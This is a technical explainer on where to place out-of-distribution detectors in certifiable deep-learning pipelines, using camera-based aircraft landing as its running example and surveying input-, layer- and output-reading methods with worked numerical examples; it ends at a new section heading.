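# Where to place out-of-distribution detectors in deep-learning systems that need safety certification

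## What does an out-of-distribution detector do?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector warns when a neural network receives data unlike the data it was trained on. It computes a number for each input, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and raises an alarm when the number passes a set limit. Engineers add a detector because a neural network returns an answer for any input. A network trained to find runways in clear daylight will still output something for a picture of thick fog or a car park, sometimes with a high confidence score. The alarm lets the rest of the system ignore the network's answer, which the detector does not correct. For example, a landing aid can drop the camera's estimate and rely on other instruments, and a car can slow down.

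Landing an aircraft by camera is a good running example because several research groups have published networks, data and detectors for it. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes landing by camera as a backup for when GPS or the radio-based Instrument Landing System is degraded, jammed or unavailable.

### One frame, from camera to controller

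The camera's sensor produces a grid of pixels. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) published about 110,000 synthetic pictures of runways on approach. They made each picture 1024 × 1024 pixels so that a runway six kilometres away stays recognisable. Preprocessing software then resizes or crops the picture to the fixed size that the network accepts and rescales the pixel values, which can remove detail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network that accepts 224 × 224 pixels, about a twentieth of the pixels in a LARD 2.0 picture.

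The network passes the picture through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. Valentin and colleagues' network divides the picture into 256 patches and ends with 384 activations for each patch. Some combinations of these activations vary with runway edges and threshold markings, and others with haze or colour.

The next steps depend on the type of network. Many landing studies use an object detector of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which draws boxes around objects, a separate task from OOD detection. Its last layer produces logits, raw scores that a simple function converts into values between 0 and 1. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the output for each candidate box as four coordinates, an "objectness" score for whether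 the box holds any object, and a probability for each class. One picture can yield thousands of boxes, many of them overlapping. A clean-up routine deletes overlapping duplicates and a threshold removes boxes with low scores, ideally leaving one box around one runway.

Software then crops the picture to that box, a second stage finds the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from where the corners appear in the picture. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes the next step, in which a Kalman filter combines this estimate with measurements from other sensors. The flight controller steers using the combined estimate.

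Small errors grow along this chain. Valentin and colleagues estimate that a corner misplaced by more than two pixels can cause a position error of up to hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. On 1,000 pictures, Theau and Ducoffe found that the solver's median position error was about 70 metres with the true corners and about 201 metres with the corners their network predicted. An OOD detector can tap the data at any stage, so each stage is a possible reading point, and an alarm at an early one stops a bad frame before the solver magnifies its errors.

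### What counts as out of distribution

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples came, together with how often each kind occurs. For pictures of runways, the cases differ in runway, angle and light. Developers have only a sample of this distribution. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), the sample was 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, all from Google Earth imagery, which cannot simulate clouds or changing weather.

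New data can differ from the training data in content or in appearance, and a change in appearance is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, fog over a runway makes the pixels paler, but the correct bounding box stays where it was. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog and other corruptions to their 2,212 test pictures. Their network made an error on 20% of the clean pictures, 29% under the heaviest fog, and 82% under the heaviest random pixel noise, the kind a faulty sensor might produce.

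Semantic shift is a change in content. Suppose an airport has closed a runway, painted large crosses on it and parked a digger on the threshold. The picture can be sharp and still show a scene that no training picture contained. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, would call the digger a novelty, because the network has no category for it. They keep "semantic shift" for familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as the crossed-out runway. They also point out that, unlike with fog, neither noise removal nor a backup sensor helps when the content is new.

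Researchers disagree about which of these shifts a detector should flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, counts only new categories as out-of-distribution. In the part of the benchmark that includes blurred pictures, flagging a blurry dog is a false alarm because the picture still shows a dog. Dario and colleagues, however, built their input check to reject blurred and foggy runways. Rejecting a blurred image can therefore count as a success on one test and an error on the other, so readers comparing detectors have to check which definition the scores are based on.

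Even with the definition settled, the boundary is a matter of degree. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These results don't show at which step the photographs left the distribution, so somebody has to choose where to draw the boundary.

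### A score and a threshold

In the usual form of a detector, as described by Zhang and colleagues, a scoring function S gives each input x a number, and the detector raises an alarm if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. Methods differ in how they compute S, but they all need a threshold.

In a made-up example, five normal frames score 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.34 and 0.61, and five OOD frames score 0.28, 0.47, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.93. The two groups overlap, as they nearly always do in practice, so no threshold separates them. The miss rate in the table is the share of OOD frames that the detector accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal frames that it rejects.

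| Threshold λ | OOD frames accepted | Miss rate | Normal frames rejected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0% | 0.34, 0.61 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.61 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0.28, 0.47 | 40% | none | 0% |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, a designer needs a better score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates OOD cases from normal ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD cases caught against the false-alarm rate as λ varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting as half. The ten scores form 25 such pairs, and the OOD frame scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score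 and 1 for a perfect one.

AUROC is useful for comparing methods but not for judging a detector on an aircraft, which has to operate at a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD cases, which is closer to what an operator would want to know. Neither figure depends on how rare OOD cases are, but rarity strongly affects the share of alarms that are false. If one frame in a thousand is OOD, a detector with the rates in the middle row of the table would raise about 200 false alarms per thousand frames and, on average, less than one correct alarm.

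Designers have plenty of normal data for choosing λ, but Guérin and colleagues note that most methods assume no examples of unsafe inputs are available in advance. Designers can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate before deployment, but the miss rate depends on which unsafe inputs the system later encounters.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A detector's alarm can be meant to signal at least three kinds of trouble, and a detector that is good at finding one kind can be poor at finding another.

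*Is the input inside the operational design domain?* The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, and engineers write it down before training anything. Dario and colleagues require, among other things, clear daylight, a fully visible runway, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle within ±10°. Most of these are facts about the aircraft and the weather, which other instruments can measure. Turning them into properties of an image takes extra work. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for runway images.

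An out-of-distribution detector can check whether an input resembles the training data. The result depends on what the developers collected, which may not match what they specified. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training pictures in the original LARD dataset against their specified limits, only 64% fell inside, and they discarded the rest before training.

An out-of-distribution detector may be meant to predict whether a particular network will be correct on a given input. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. Another network trained on the same pictures would have a different scope. For bounding boxes, "correct" needs a tolerance. Dario and colleagues accept a predicted box if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together.

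A frame taken one nautical mile out on a clear day, with the aircraft banking at 12°, is outside the operational design domain because the bank limit is 10°. It still looks like the training images in brightness, colour and markings, and the network will probably put the box in the right place. If the wings were level, the frame would be inside the domain, but the network might put the box around a taxiway instead of the runway. Neither the domain limits nor the frame's similarity to the training data would reveal that error.

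Such disagreements are common. Dario and colleagues tested a monitor that compared only the aircraft's position and attitude with the domain limits. It rejected about 20% of the test pictures, and the network had been right on more than three quarters of those. The network was wrong on another 16% of all test pictures that lay inside the limits. Resemblance to the training data is also an imperfect guide to whether the network is right. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had been trained on. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the labels that showed which dataset each picture came from. When the OOD pictures showed entirely new categories, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments. With covariate shifts it missed more, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

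The literature blurs the three questions, partly through its vocabulary. Hodge and colleagues use OOD detection to mean detecting when a system has left its operational design domain. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for monitors that read only the input, and call those that read the network's layers or output out-of-model-scope monitors. The more common usage covers all of these. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the confusion to the methods themselves. Many treat an uncertain prediction, or activations far from the usual ones, as proof that the input is out of distribution, although an in-distribution input can produce either.

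### Why a learned network is hard to certify

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. For aircraft in Europe, the authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Developers often organise their evidence as a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments, covering the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements. With conventional software, much of that evidence comes from tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check the code. With a learned network, this tracing fails near the start because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like, which is why developers turned to a network. Engineers can trace the program code, a small set of routines for multiplying and adding, but this tells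 them little because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned weights, and no single weight implements a requirement.

Testing alone cannot fill the gap. Valentin and colleagues observe that good results on a finite test set may reveal little about inputs outside it, and may not distinguish a network that has learned the shape of runways from one that relies on an accidental regularity in the pictures. Exhaustive checking works for small problems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compared collision-avoidance networks with the correct answer at every point of a grid, which was possible because the inputs were a handful of quantities such as distance and bearing. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 input values, which have too many combinations to check. Part of the safety argument therefore has to rest on what the system does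 in flight when it receives an untested input. An OOD detector can supply some of that part, if its makers can also produce evidence that the detector works.

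## At which points in a pipeline can a detector read?

In the landing system, a detector can read the picture, the activations inside the network, or the scores and boxes it outputs. Ferreira and colleagues divide monitoring methods the same way, but add a fourth source, sensors that the network does not use. In one of their examples, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) checks the shapes that a network has marked out in a road scene. In another, a second camera reveals objects that the network missed. Such checks suit tasks that involve geometry. A lidar can confirm that something is standing on the road, but not whether it is a pedestrian.

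An input-reading detector can read either the camera's full frame or the resized version that goes to the network. If it reads the full frame, it can raise an alarm about speckle that resizing would have averaged away. The resized version is exactly what the network gets, so the detector also receives any damage from faulty resizing software. Engineers have to specify which version they mean.

The table arranges twelve methods by the data they use to compute their scores. Softmax turns a classifier's logits into class probabilities that add up to 1. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress a picture and rebuild it.

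| Method | Data behind the score | Reading point |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | Brightness, saturation, entropy, amount of edges | Input |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | The picture and the autoencoder's copy of it | Input |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations from early and late layers | Layers |
| k-nearest neighbours | Activations | Layers |
| Dissector | Activations from several layers | Layers |
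| Box abstraction | Activations of a chosen layer, or logits | Layers or output |
| ViM | Activations and logits | Layers and output |
| ReAct | Logits, after clipping activations | Output |
| ODIN | Softmax probabilities, after altering the picture | Output |
| Maximum softmax probability | The highest softmax probability | Output |
| Energy score | All the logits | Output |
| Flicker check | Predicted boxes in successive frames | Output |

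### Methods that touch several points

A detector can alter data at one point in the pipeline and compute its score at another. ODIN, a method for image classifiers, slightly alters the image, runs the network on the result and compares the highest softmax probability with a threshold. It needs access to the input but computes its score from the output, and Ferreira et al. and Dario et al. both list it as an output method. The system normally also needs a prediction for the unaltered image, so the network has to run more than once per frame.

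ReAct clips unusually large activations in the second-to-last layer (with a limit of 2, an activation of 9 becomes 2) and computes a score from the resulting logits. The survey by Dario and colleagues counts it among the confidence-score methods, while the one by Ferreira and colleagues discusses truncating activations in that layer under internal representations. For a safety engineer, the classification matters less than whether the system also takes its prediction from the altered logits. If it does, the detector has changed the network it monitors, and earlier accuracy tests no longer fully apply. Computing the last layer twice avoids this, once with the original activations for the prediction and once with the clipped ones for the score.

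Classified by the source of their scores, ODIN and ReAct belong at the output. ViM has no single place in this classification because it combines a score from activations with one from logits. Dissector reads several layers to check whether they support the same decision, and the Mahalanobis method fits statistical distributions to both early and late layers. "Layers" is also a broad category, since early layers capture raw detail and later ones interpret it, as Ferreira and colleagues note. A detector on the first layer therefore arguably has more in common with one that reads the input than with one on the last layer.

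A detector's description can also be misleading about where the detector reads. Dario and colleagues describe their box-abstraction monitor as working on internal features, but it reads the logits, so it is an output-reading detector in the three-way division. Their experiment is therefore not a test of the hidden layers.

Software has to specify what a detector reads more exactly than surveys do, because code fails when it receives the wrong data. *Detectors*, a documentation page for the PyTorch-OOD library of detection methods, has a table of what each detector takes as input. Of its 35 entries, 20 take activations ("features", "feature maps" or "several layers"), nine take logits and six take "model inputs". Those six probably still read from the network rather than judging the image directly, because every family of methods on the page relies on a network's probabilities, logits, activations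 or gradients. Their code most likely needs the image to run the network itself. A check on brightness alone would not fit any of these families, and an engineer who chose only from this library might never consider one.

In the same table, 11 of the 13 detectors that take "features" need fitting on in-distribution data before use, compared with three of the nine that take logits.

### Filters, wrappers and access to the network

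Hodge and colleagues classify detectors by their relation to the monitored network M. A filter is part of the network, written M_OOD ⊂ M, and uses the network's features. A wrapper is a second algorithm around the network, written M_OOD(M). They describe filters as efficient, because only one algorithm runs, but say their performance depends on the network's. Wrappers, they say, produce independent results that developers can tailor to the task. The distinction seems useful for certification, since replacing a filter could mean approving the network again.

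Some of their examples fit. One filter adds a branch to the network that outputs a confidence value, and one wrapper is an autoencoder that compares driving scenes with its own reconstructions of them. Many others don't fit:

- The Mahalanobis method uses the classifier's features, as a filter does by definition, but the survey lists it as a wrapper.
- ODIN is a filter, while Generalized ODIN, a modification that needs only in-distribution data, is a wrapper.
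- The maximum softmax probability is a filter where the survey introduces it, and falls under wrappers where the survey reports a comparison of post-processing methods.
- A method that combines an autoencoder with the Mahalanobis distance appears under both headings.

The survey also calls wrappers "often model-specific" in one place and "model-agnostic" in another. This inconsistency arises because its definitions mix the question of whether a detector uses data from inside the network with the question of whether it is a separate piece of software. A Mahalanobis detector uses such data and is separate software, so it satisfies both definitions. A designer would do better to ask the two questions separately, since each has a clear answer on its own.

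Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead classify methods by whether they have to control how developers train the network. Training-driven methods do. For example, LogitNorm holds the length of the logit vector constant during training to reduce overconfidence. Training-agnostic methods work on a network that is already trained. The survey divides these into test-time methods, which use the samples that arrive in operation to improve detection, and post-hoc methods, which do not. Methods built on large pre-trained models form a separate group.

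Detectors that read at the same point can fall into different categories of this scheme. LogitNorm and the maximum softmax probability both concern the output, but only LogitNorm requires new training. Ferreira and colleagues point out that when developers train a network jointly with its rejection function, they must retrain the whole model if they later change the monitor. Test-time methods raise a different problem for a certifier, because a detector that adapts in service is no longer quite the one that the developers tested.

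### Can an alarm show what went wrong?

Dario and colleagues define three types of monitor by the threat each targets. Operational-design-domain monitors usually apply simple rules to data from other instruments, and in their view such rules can be verified and certified. OOD monitors read only the input, and perhaps its metadata, to detect inputs that are inside the specified domain but outside the training distribution. Out-of-model-scope monitors read layers or outputs to detect the network's errors. Under these definitions, most well-known "OOD detectors", including ODIN, ReAct and the Mahalanobis method, are not OOD monitors.

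Their reason is that activations depend on both the picture and the learned weights. Suppose a layer-reading detector raises an alarm during an approach. Low sun may have produced glare that no training picture contained, or the picture may be ordinary and the network may be responding to a taxiway as if it were a runway. Both can produce unusual activations, and the detector reduces them to a single score, so nobody can identify the cause from the alarm. An alarm based on the picture's brightness and edges does not have this ambiguity, because it is computed without the network.

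The argument is sound for input-reading detectors that use simple image statistics but weaker for those that are neural networks. An autoencoder can reconstruct an image of an ordinary runway badly and raise an alarm because of a gap in its own training. Ferreira and colleagues similarly warn that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it monitors.

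The categories are also hard to keep apart in practice. Dario and colleagues exclude fog from their operational design domain, so by definition a foggy picture should count as a domain violation. But the domain monitor can't detect fog at its reading point because their dataset has no weather information, so the OOD monitor has to reject fog instead.

A common objection is that the cause of an alarm doesn't matter. The landing system has to determine whether the box is reliable, and a wrong box is dangerous whether glare or a badly learned feature caused it. Ferreira and colleagues take roughly this view and want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. This standard needs little new data, because the test pictures stay the same and only the labels change, from "in or out of distribution" to "right or wrong". Dario and colleagues themselves insist on it for out-of-model-scope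 monitors.

The reply is convincing for the decision to reject a frame, but the cause matters again once the system has rejected it. Software can try to remove haze or correct the exposure, but only if something has identified that problem. The maintenance team also needs to know the cause, since a run of strange pictures is a reason to collect new training data, while errors on ordinary pictures suggest a fault in the network or in how it was trained. Ferreira and colleagues keep part of the distinction for testing. They want developers to test a monitor on every threat identified in the safety analysis, because it may catch errors reliably under one threat but poorly under another.

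Detectors at two points in the pipeline can partly diagnose a problem. One combined system in the survey, by Buerkle and colleagues, checks the input with an autoencoder and also checks whether the predictions are plausible in space and time. If only the plausibility check raises an alarm, the problem is more likely to be in the network than in the input. This inference can be wrong, because the input check may have missed something. For instance, a check that measures an image's overall brightness or saturation could miss a small digger on the runway threshold, which would hardly change either.

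### When a detector runs and what it can block

Where a detector reads determines only the earliest moment it can start. Dario and colleagues run their monitors in series, checking the domain limits first and then the image statistics, before running the network and finally the box monitor. They reason that monitors that don't need the network should run before it. But a detector that reads the input could also run in parallel with the network on the same frame, with the system holding back the prediction until both have finished.

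The choice affects delay. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the detector takes 10 milliseconds and the network 30. An accepted frame takes 40 milliseconds if the detector runs before the network (in series) and 30 if they run at the same time (in parallel), provided that the hardware can run both at full speed. Running them in series saves computation on rejected frames, because the network never processes them. A layer-reading detector can start as soon as its layer is ready, while the later layers are still running. Delay also depends on the method, and some methods take much longer than a single pass through the network. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, estimates uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

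If a detector raises its alarm before the network starts, the system can keep the frame out of the network. If the alarm comes later, the system can still withhold the predicted box from the software that calculates the aircraft's position. For a network that processes each frame separately, the two cases differ mostly in computing time, since a wrong box does no harm until other software uses it. An output-reading detector can therefore block a bad prediction as effectively as an input-reading one, if it detects the problem and finishes in time.

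A detector must flag a wrong position before the Kalman filter combines it with other measurements. After that, the error carries over into the filter's later estimates, and discarding the frame no longer removes it. A flicker check can easily be too late, because it compares boxes across at least two frames and raises an alarm when an object appears and then vanishes. By then the filter may have used the first frame, unless the system delays every prediction.

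A monitor also needs its own input data to be available. Dario and colleagues assume that GPS-like sensors supply the aircraft's position to their domain monitor. If GPS fails and the camera is the backup, the domain monitor loses its position data just when the aircraft most needs the camera. Detectors that read the image or the network keep working.

Blocking a prediction is useful only if the system has something safe to do without it. Ferreira and colleagues observe that simple controllers without machine learning are hard to design for systems that rely on vision, so these systems often default to handing control to a human or braking hard. A human may not react quickly enough, and an emergency stop on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

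## What can a detector see in the input?

An input-reading detector uses data available before the network runs: the picture and, in some designs, measurements from other instruments. The simplest version does not use the picture.

### Limits on position, speed and angle

A rule-based check compares readings from other sensors with the written limits of the operational design domain. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A YOLO network searched pictures from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site. The limits were a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within ±10° and a position inside a set of geofences (boundaries on a map). Each limit controls some aspect of the picture. A person covers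 fewer pixels from higher up, speed causes blur, and the plain background of the airfield gives way to trees, streets and cars beyond it.

The rules are only a few comparisons, but the readings need preparation. Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the drone's software subtracts the terrain height stored in a map, and any error in the map carries over into the check. For runways, Dario and colleagues' limits include a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°, or a height of roughly 71 to 123 metres at one nautical mile.

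Torens and colleagues made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. On several flights they deliberately broke the limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. In 587 hand-labelled pictures from all the flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the pictures that met the limits, these figures were 87% and 96%. Part of this gain comes from how far outside the limits some flights were, so an operator who rarely exceeds them would gain less.

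On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. It met the limits on height, speed and angle even though the network was receiving blurred pictures, because those limits apply to the aircraft's state and can't detect a fault in the camera.

Engineers can also learn the limits from data. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a framework that learns to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its domain. This helps when nobody can write the limits down, but learned limits are harder to review than a written rule such as "20 to 50 metres", which a reviewer can read and dispute.

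### Four numbers from each picture

To catch faults such as the tape, Torens and colleagues calculate four properties of every frame, each with a value between 0 and 1. They chose these properties after interviewing perception experts.

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255. Extreme values suggest under- or overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
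- Entropy stands in for contrast, which has no standard measure. The formula is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. A picture that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has the maximum of 8, so dividing by 8 gives the score.
- The edge score is the share of pixels where a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, gives a value of at least 25.

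Before deployment, developers calculate the four properties for every training picture and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property. They then cut off the extremes, where the network had little or no training data. Dario and colleagues, who adapted the method to runways, give 1% as an example cut-off.

The table works through a hazy runway frame of 224 × 224 pixels, with invented measurements and limits.

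| Property | Measurement | Score | Accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey level 168 of 255 | 0.66 | 0.31–0.72 | Inside |
| Saturation | Average 20 of 255 | 0.08 | 0.12–0.55 | Outside |
| Entropy | 5.6 of 8 bits | 0.70 | 0.62–0.95 | Inside |
| Edges | 1,003 of 50,176 pixels | 0.02 | 0.04–0.30 | Outside |

The simplest version rejects a frame if any property is outside its range, so false alarms can add up. If each of the four ranges excludes 1% of normal frames, together they exclude between 1% and 4%, depending on how often the same frames fail several checks.

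Checking each property against its own range also misses odd combinations of ordinary values. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for correlations. They apply it to the four image properties rather than to a network's activations. Suppose brightness and saturation usually move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8. A picture with both values 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 4.7. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is only 1.6, because that combination is common.

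In the tape test, brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same with and without the tape. Only the edge score separated the blurred images from the clear ones. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison flights, so the team concluded that a monitor of this kind could easily detect the simulated fault. However, the test covered only one kind of fault at one airfield.

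Fog and blur change nearly every pixel, so they shift averages taken over the whole frame, but a new object usually changes too few pixels to shift them much. Suppose the digger on the closed runway covers 200 of the 50,176 pixels and makes each of them 100 grey levels brighter. The brightness score rises by 0.0016. The digger's outline might add 100 edge pixels, which would raise the edge score by 0.002. Neither increase would push an ordinary frame's score out of its range. Adding more such statistics would not help much, because none of them represents what the picture shows. Dario and colleagues say that detecting a semantic shift takes a method complex enough to interpret the content.

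### Rebuilding the picture

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses a picture x into a much shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into a copy x̂. Developers train both halves on normal pictures to make the copy as close as possible. Because the code is too short to hold an arbitrary picture, the encoder comes to keep the patterns that are common in the training set, and a picture with other patterns should come back damaged. The usual score is the mean squared reconstruction error over the picture's n pixel values:

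E(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the copy has 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0)/4 = 0.005.

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, tested this score on simulated street scenes. They attached a decoder to the frozen encoder of the network they were monitoring, so their detector is a hybrid that also reads the network's layers. They trained the decoder on 2,392 pictures of dawn and treated all other seasons, times of day and weather as out of distribution. The scores of single pictures overlapped too much to separate the two groups. The mean squared error ran from about 0.006 to 0.016 for most dawn pictures and from 0.01 to 0.05 for most of the others. They report it as a signal-to-noise ratio on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the score over 50 consecutive frames separated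 the groups completely.

At five frames per second, though, 50 frames take ten seconds. Averaging over that period suits a slow change, such as nightfall, but would dilute the effect of an object that appears for half a second. Averaging over the pixels in a frame causes a similar problem. If the decoder's squared error is 0.25 on each of the digger's 200 pixels, the frame's average error rises by only 0.001, a small fraction of the spread among Sämann and Gross's dawn pictures. Scoring the worst patch instead of the whole frame would make the digger stand out more, but it would probably do the same for harmless fine detail.

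Reconstruction error was also a poor guide to whether the monitored network was right. Sämann and Gross found only a very slight tendency for better reconstructions to go with better predictions among the dawn pictures, and among the others, better reconstructions tended to go with worse predictions.

A variational autoencoder gives each number in the code a mean μ and a variance σ², and training pulls these towards 0 and 1, the values for a standard bell curve. A detector can then score the code without running the decoder to make the copy, which saves time and matters on small computers. The usual score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard curve, which for one number is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ² = 1.

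Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured that time on small robot cars. One detector checked single images for unusual brightness and rain. The other applied encoders to optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, to find rain and snow. On a Raspberry Pi without an accelerator, the original optical-flow detector took 121 milliseconds per result, or about eight frames per second. A car at 100 km/h travels 3.4 metres in that time. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, the same detector kept up with 20 frames per second, or 40 with smaller images and 8-bit arithmetic. Both Jetson figures assume that the computer runs nothing else, which is unlikely on a real vehicle.

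Smaller pictures save calculation time, but the loss in detection accuracy depends on the type of shift. With colour pictures of 26 × 26 pixels, the first detector reached an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, which is no better than guessing. Presumably the raindrops disappear when the picture shrinks. This detector also combines evidence from the last 20 frames, which span one second at the planned frame rate, so calculation time is only part of the delay.

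### When foreign pictures score as more likely

Learning the probability distribution of the training pictures and rejecting improbable inputs seems more principled. Some generative models, networks that can produce new examples resembling their training data, also compute or approximate a probability density p(x) for any picture. Researchers call this density the likelihood in this context. The idea of rejecting low-density inputs dates back to at least 1994.

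In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that detectors which reject low-likelihood inputs can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each picture, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model typically gave a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a CIFAR-10 picture. Such a detector would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 pictures.

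Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, as did Glow when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this asymmetry by variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the region that the CIFAR-10 pictures occupy. If the averages are equal, the expected difference in log-likelihood between foreign data q and training data p* is approximately

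½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here x₀ is the shared average, Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices, which describe how much the pixels vary, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second derivative ∇² log p is negative around a peak. If the foreign data vary less, the difference in brackets is also negative, so the product is positive. The team derived the sign for a restricted version of Glow, so for other models the formula is a plausible explanation, not a proof. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood, as expected from the formula, and pictures of a single uniform colour scored highest. A frame filled with thick fog is close to a uniform picture, so a detector of this kind might well rate it as more normal than a clear runway.

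A model can give its highest density to pictures it would almost never produce. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence almost certainly won't occur, because sequences with about 600 heads are vastly more numerous, though each is less probable. In the same way, a standard bell curve in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, which is about 55 for d = 3,072. The region that holds nearly all the samples is called the typical set.

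Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test that rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M pictures, it raises an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ| > ε

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. To set ε, developers repeatedly draw batches from normal pictures that they kept out of training and see how far the average strays. The earlier experiment shows the effect. The CIFAR-10 training pictures averaged 3.386 bits per dimension, so new CIFAR-10 pictures differ from them by 0.078 and house numbers by 0.997. A limit of 0.2, say, would separate the two averages easily.

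The test succeeded on several of the pairs where plain likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair varied drastically between generative models. It also can't catch foreign pictures whose likelihoods fall in the normal range. The test is harder to use for landing, because an alarm on a single frame means M = 1, where chance variation is greatest, and combining successive frames breaks the test's assumption that the pictures are independent. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Choi and colleagues had considered typicality as an explanation and decided that it was not a crucial factor.

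Other researchers changed the score. The likelihood-ratio method trains a second model on perturbed images, so that it mostly captures background, and compares the two models' likelihoods. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.93 for this method on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and reports better results from its own method, which uses the gradient of the log density. The original failure is therefore avoidable, at least on the pair of datasets that made it famous, but a designer still has to find out whether these methods work on images of runways.

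### A second model that interprets the scene

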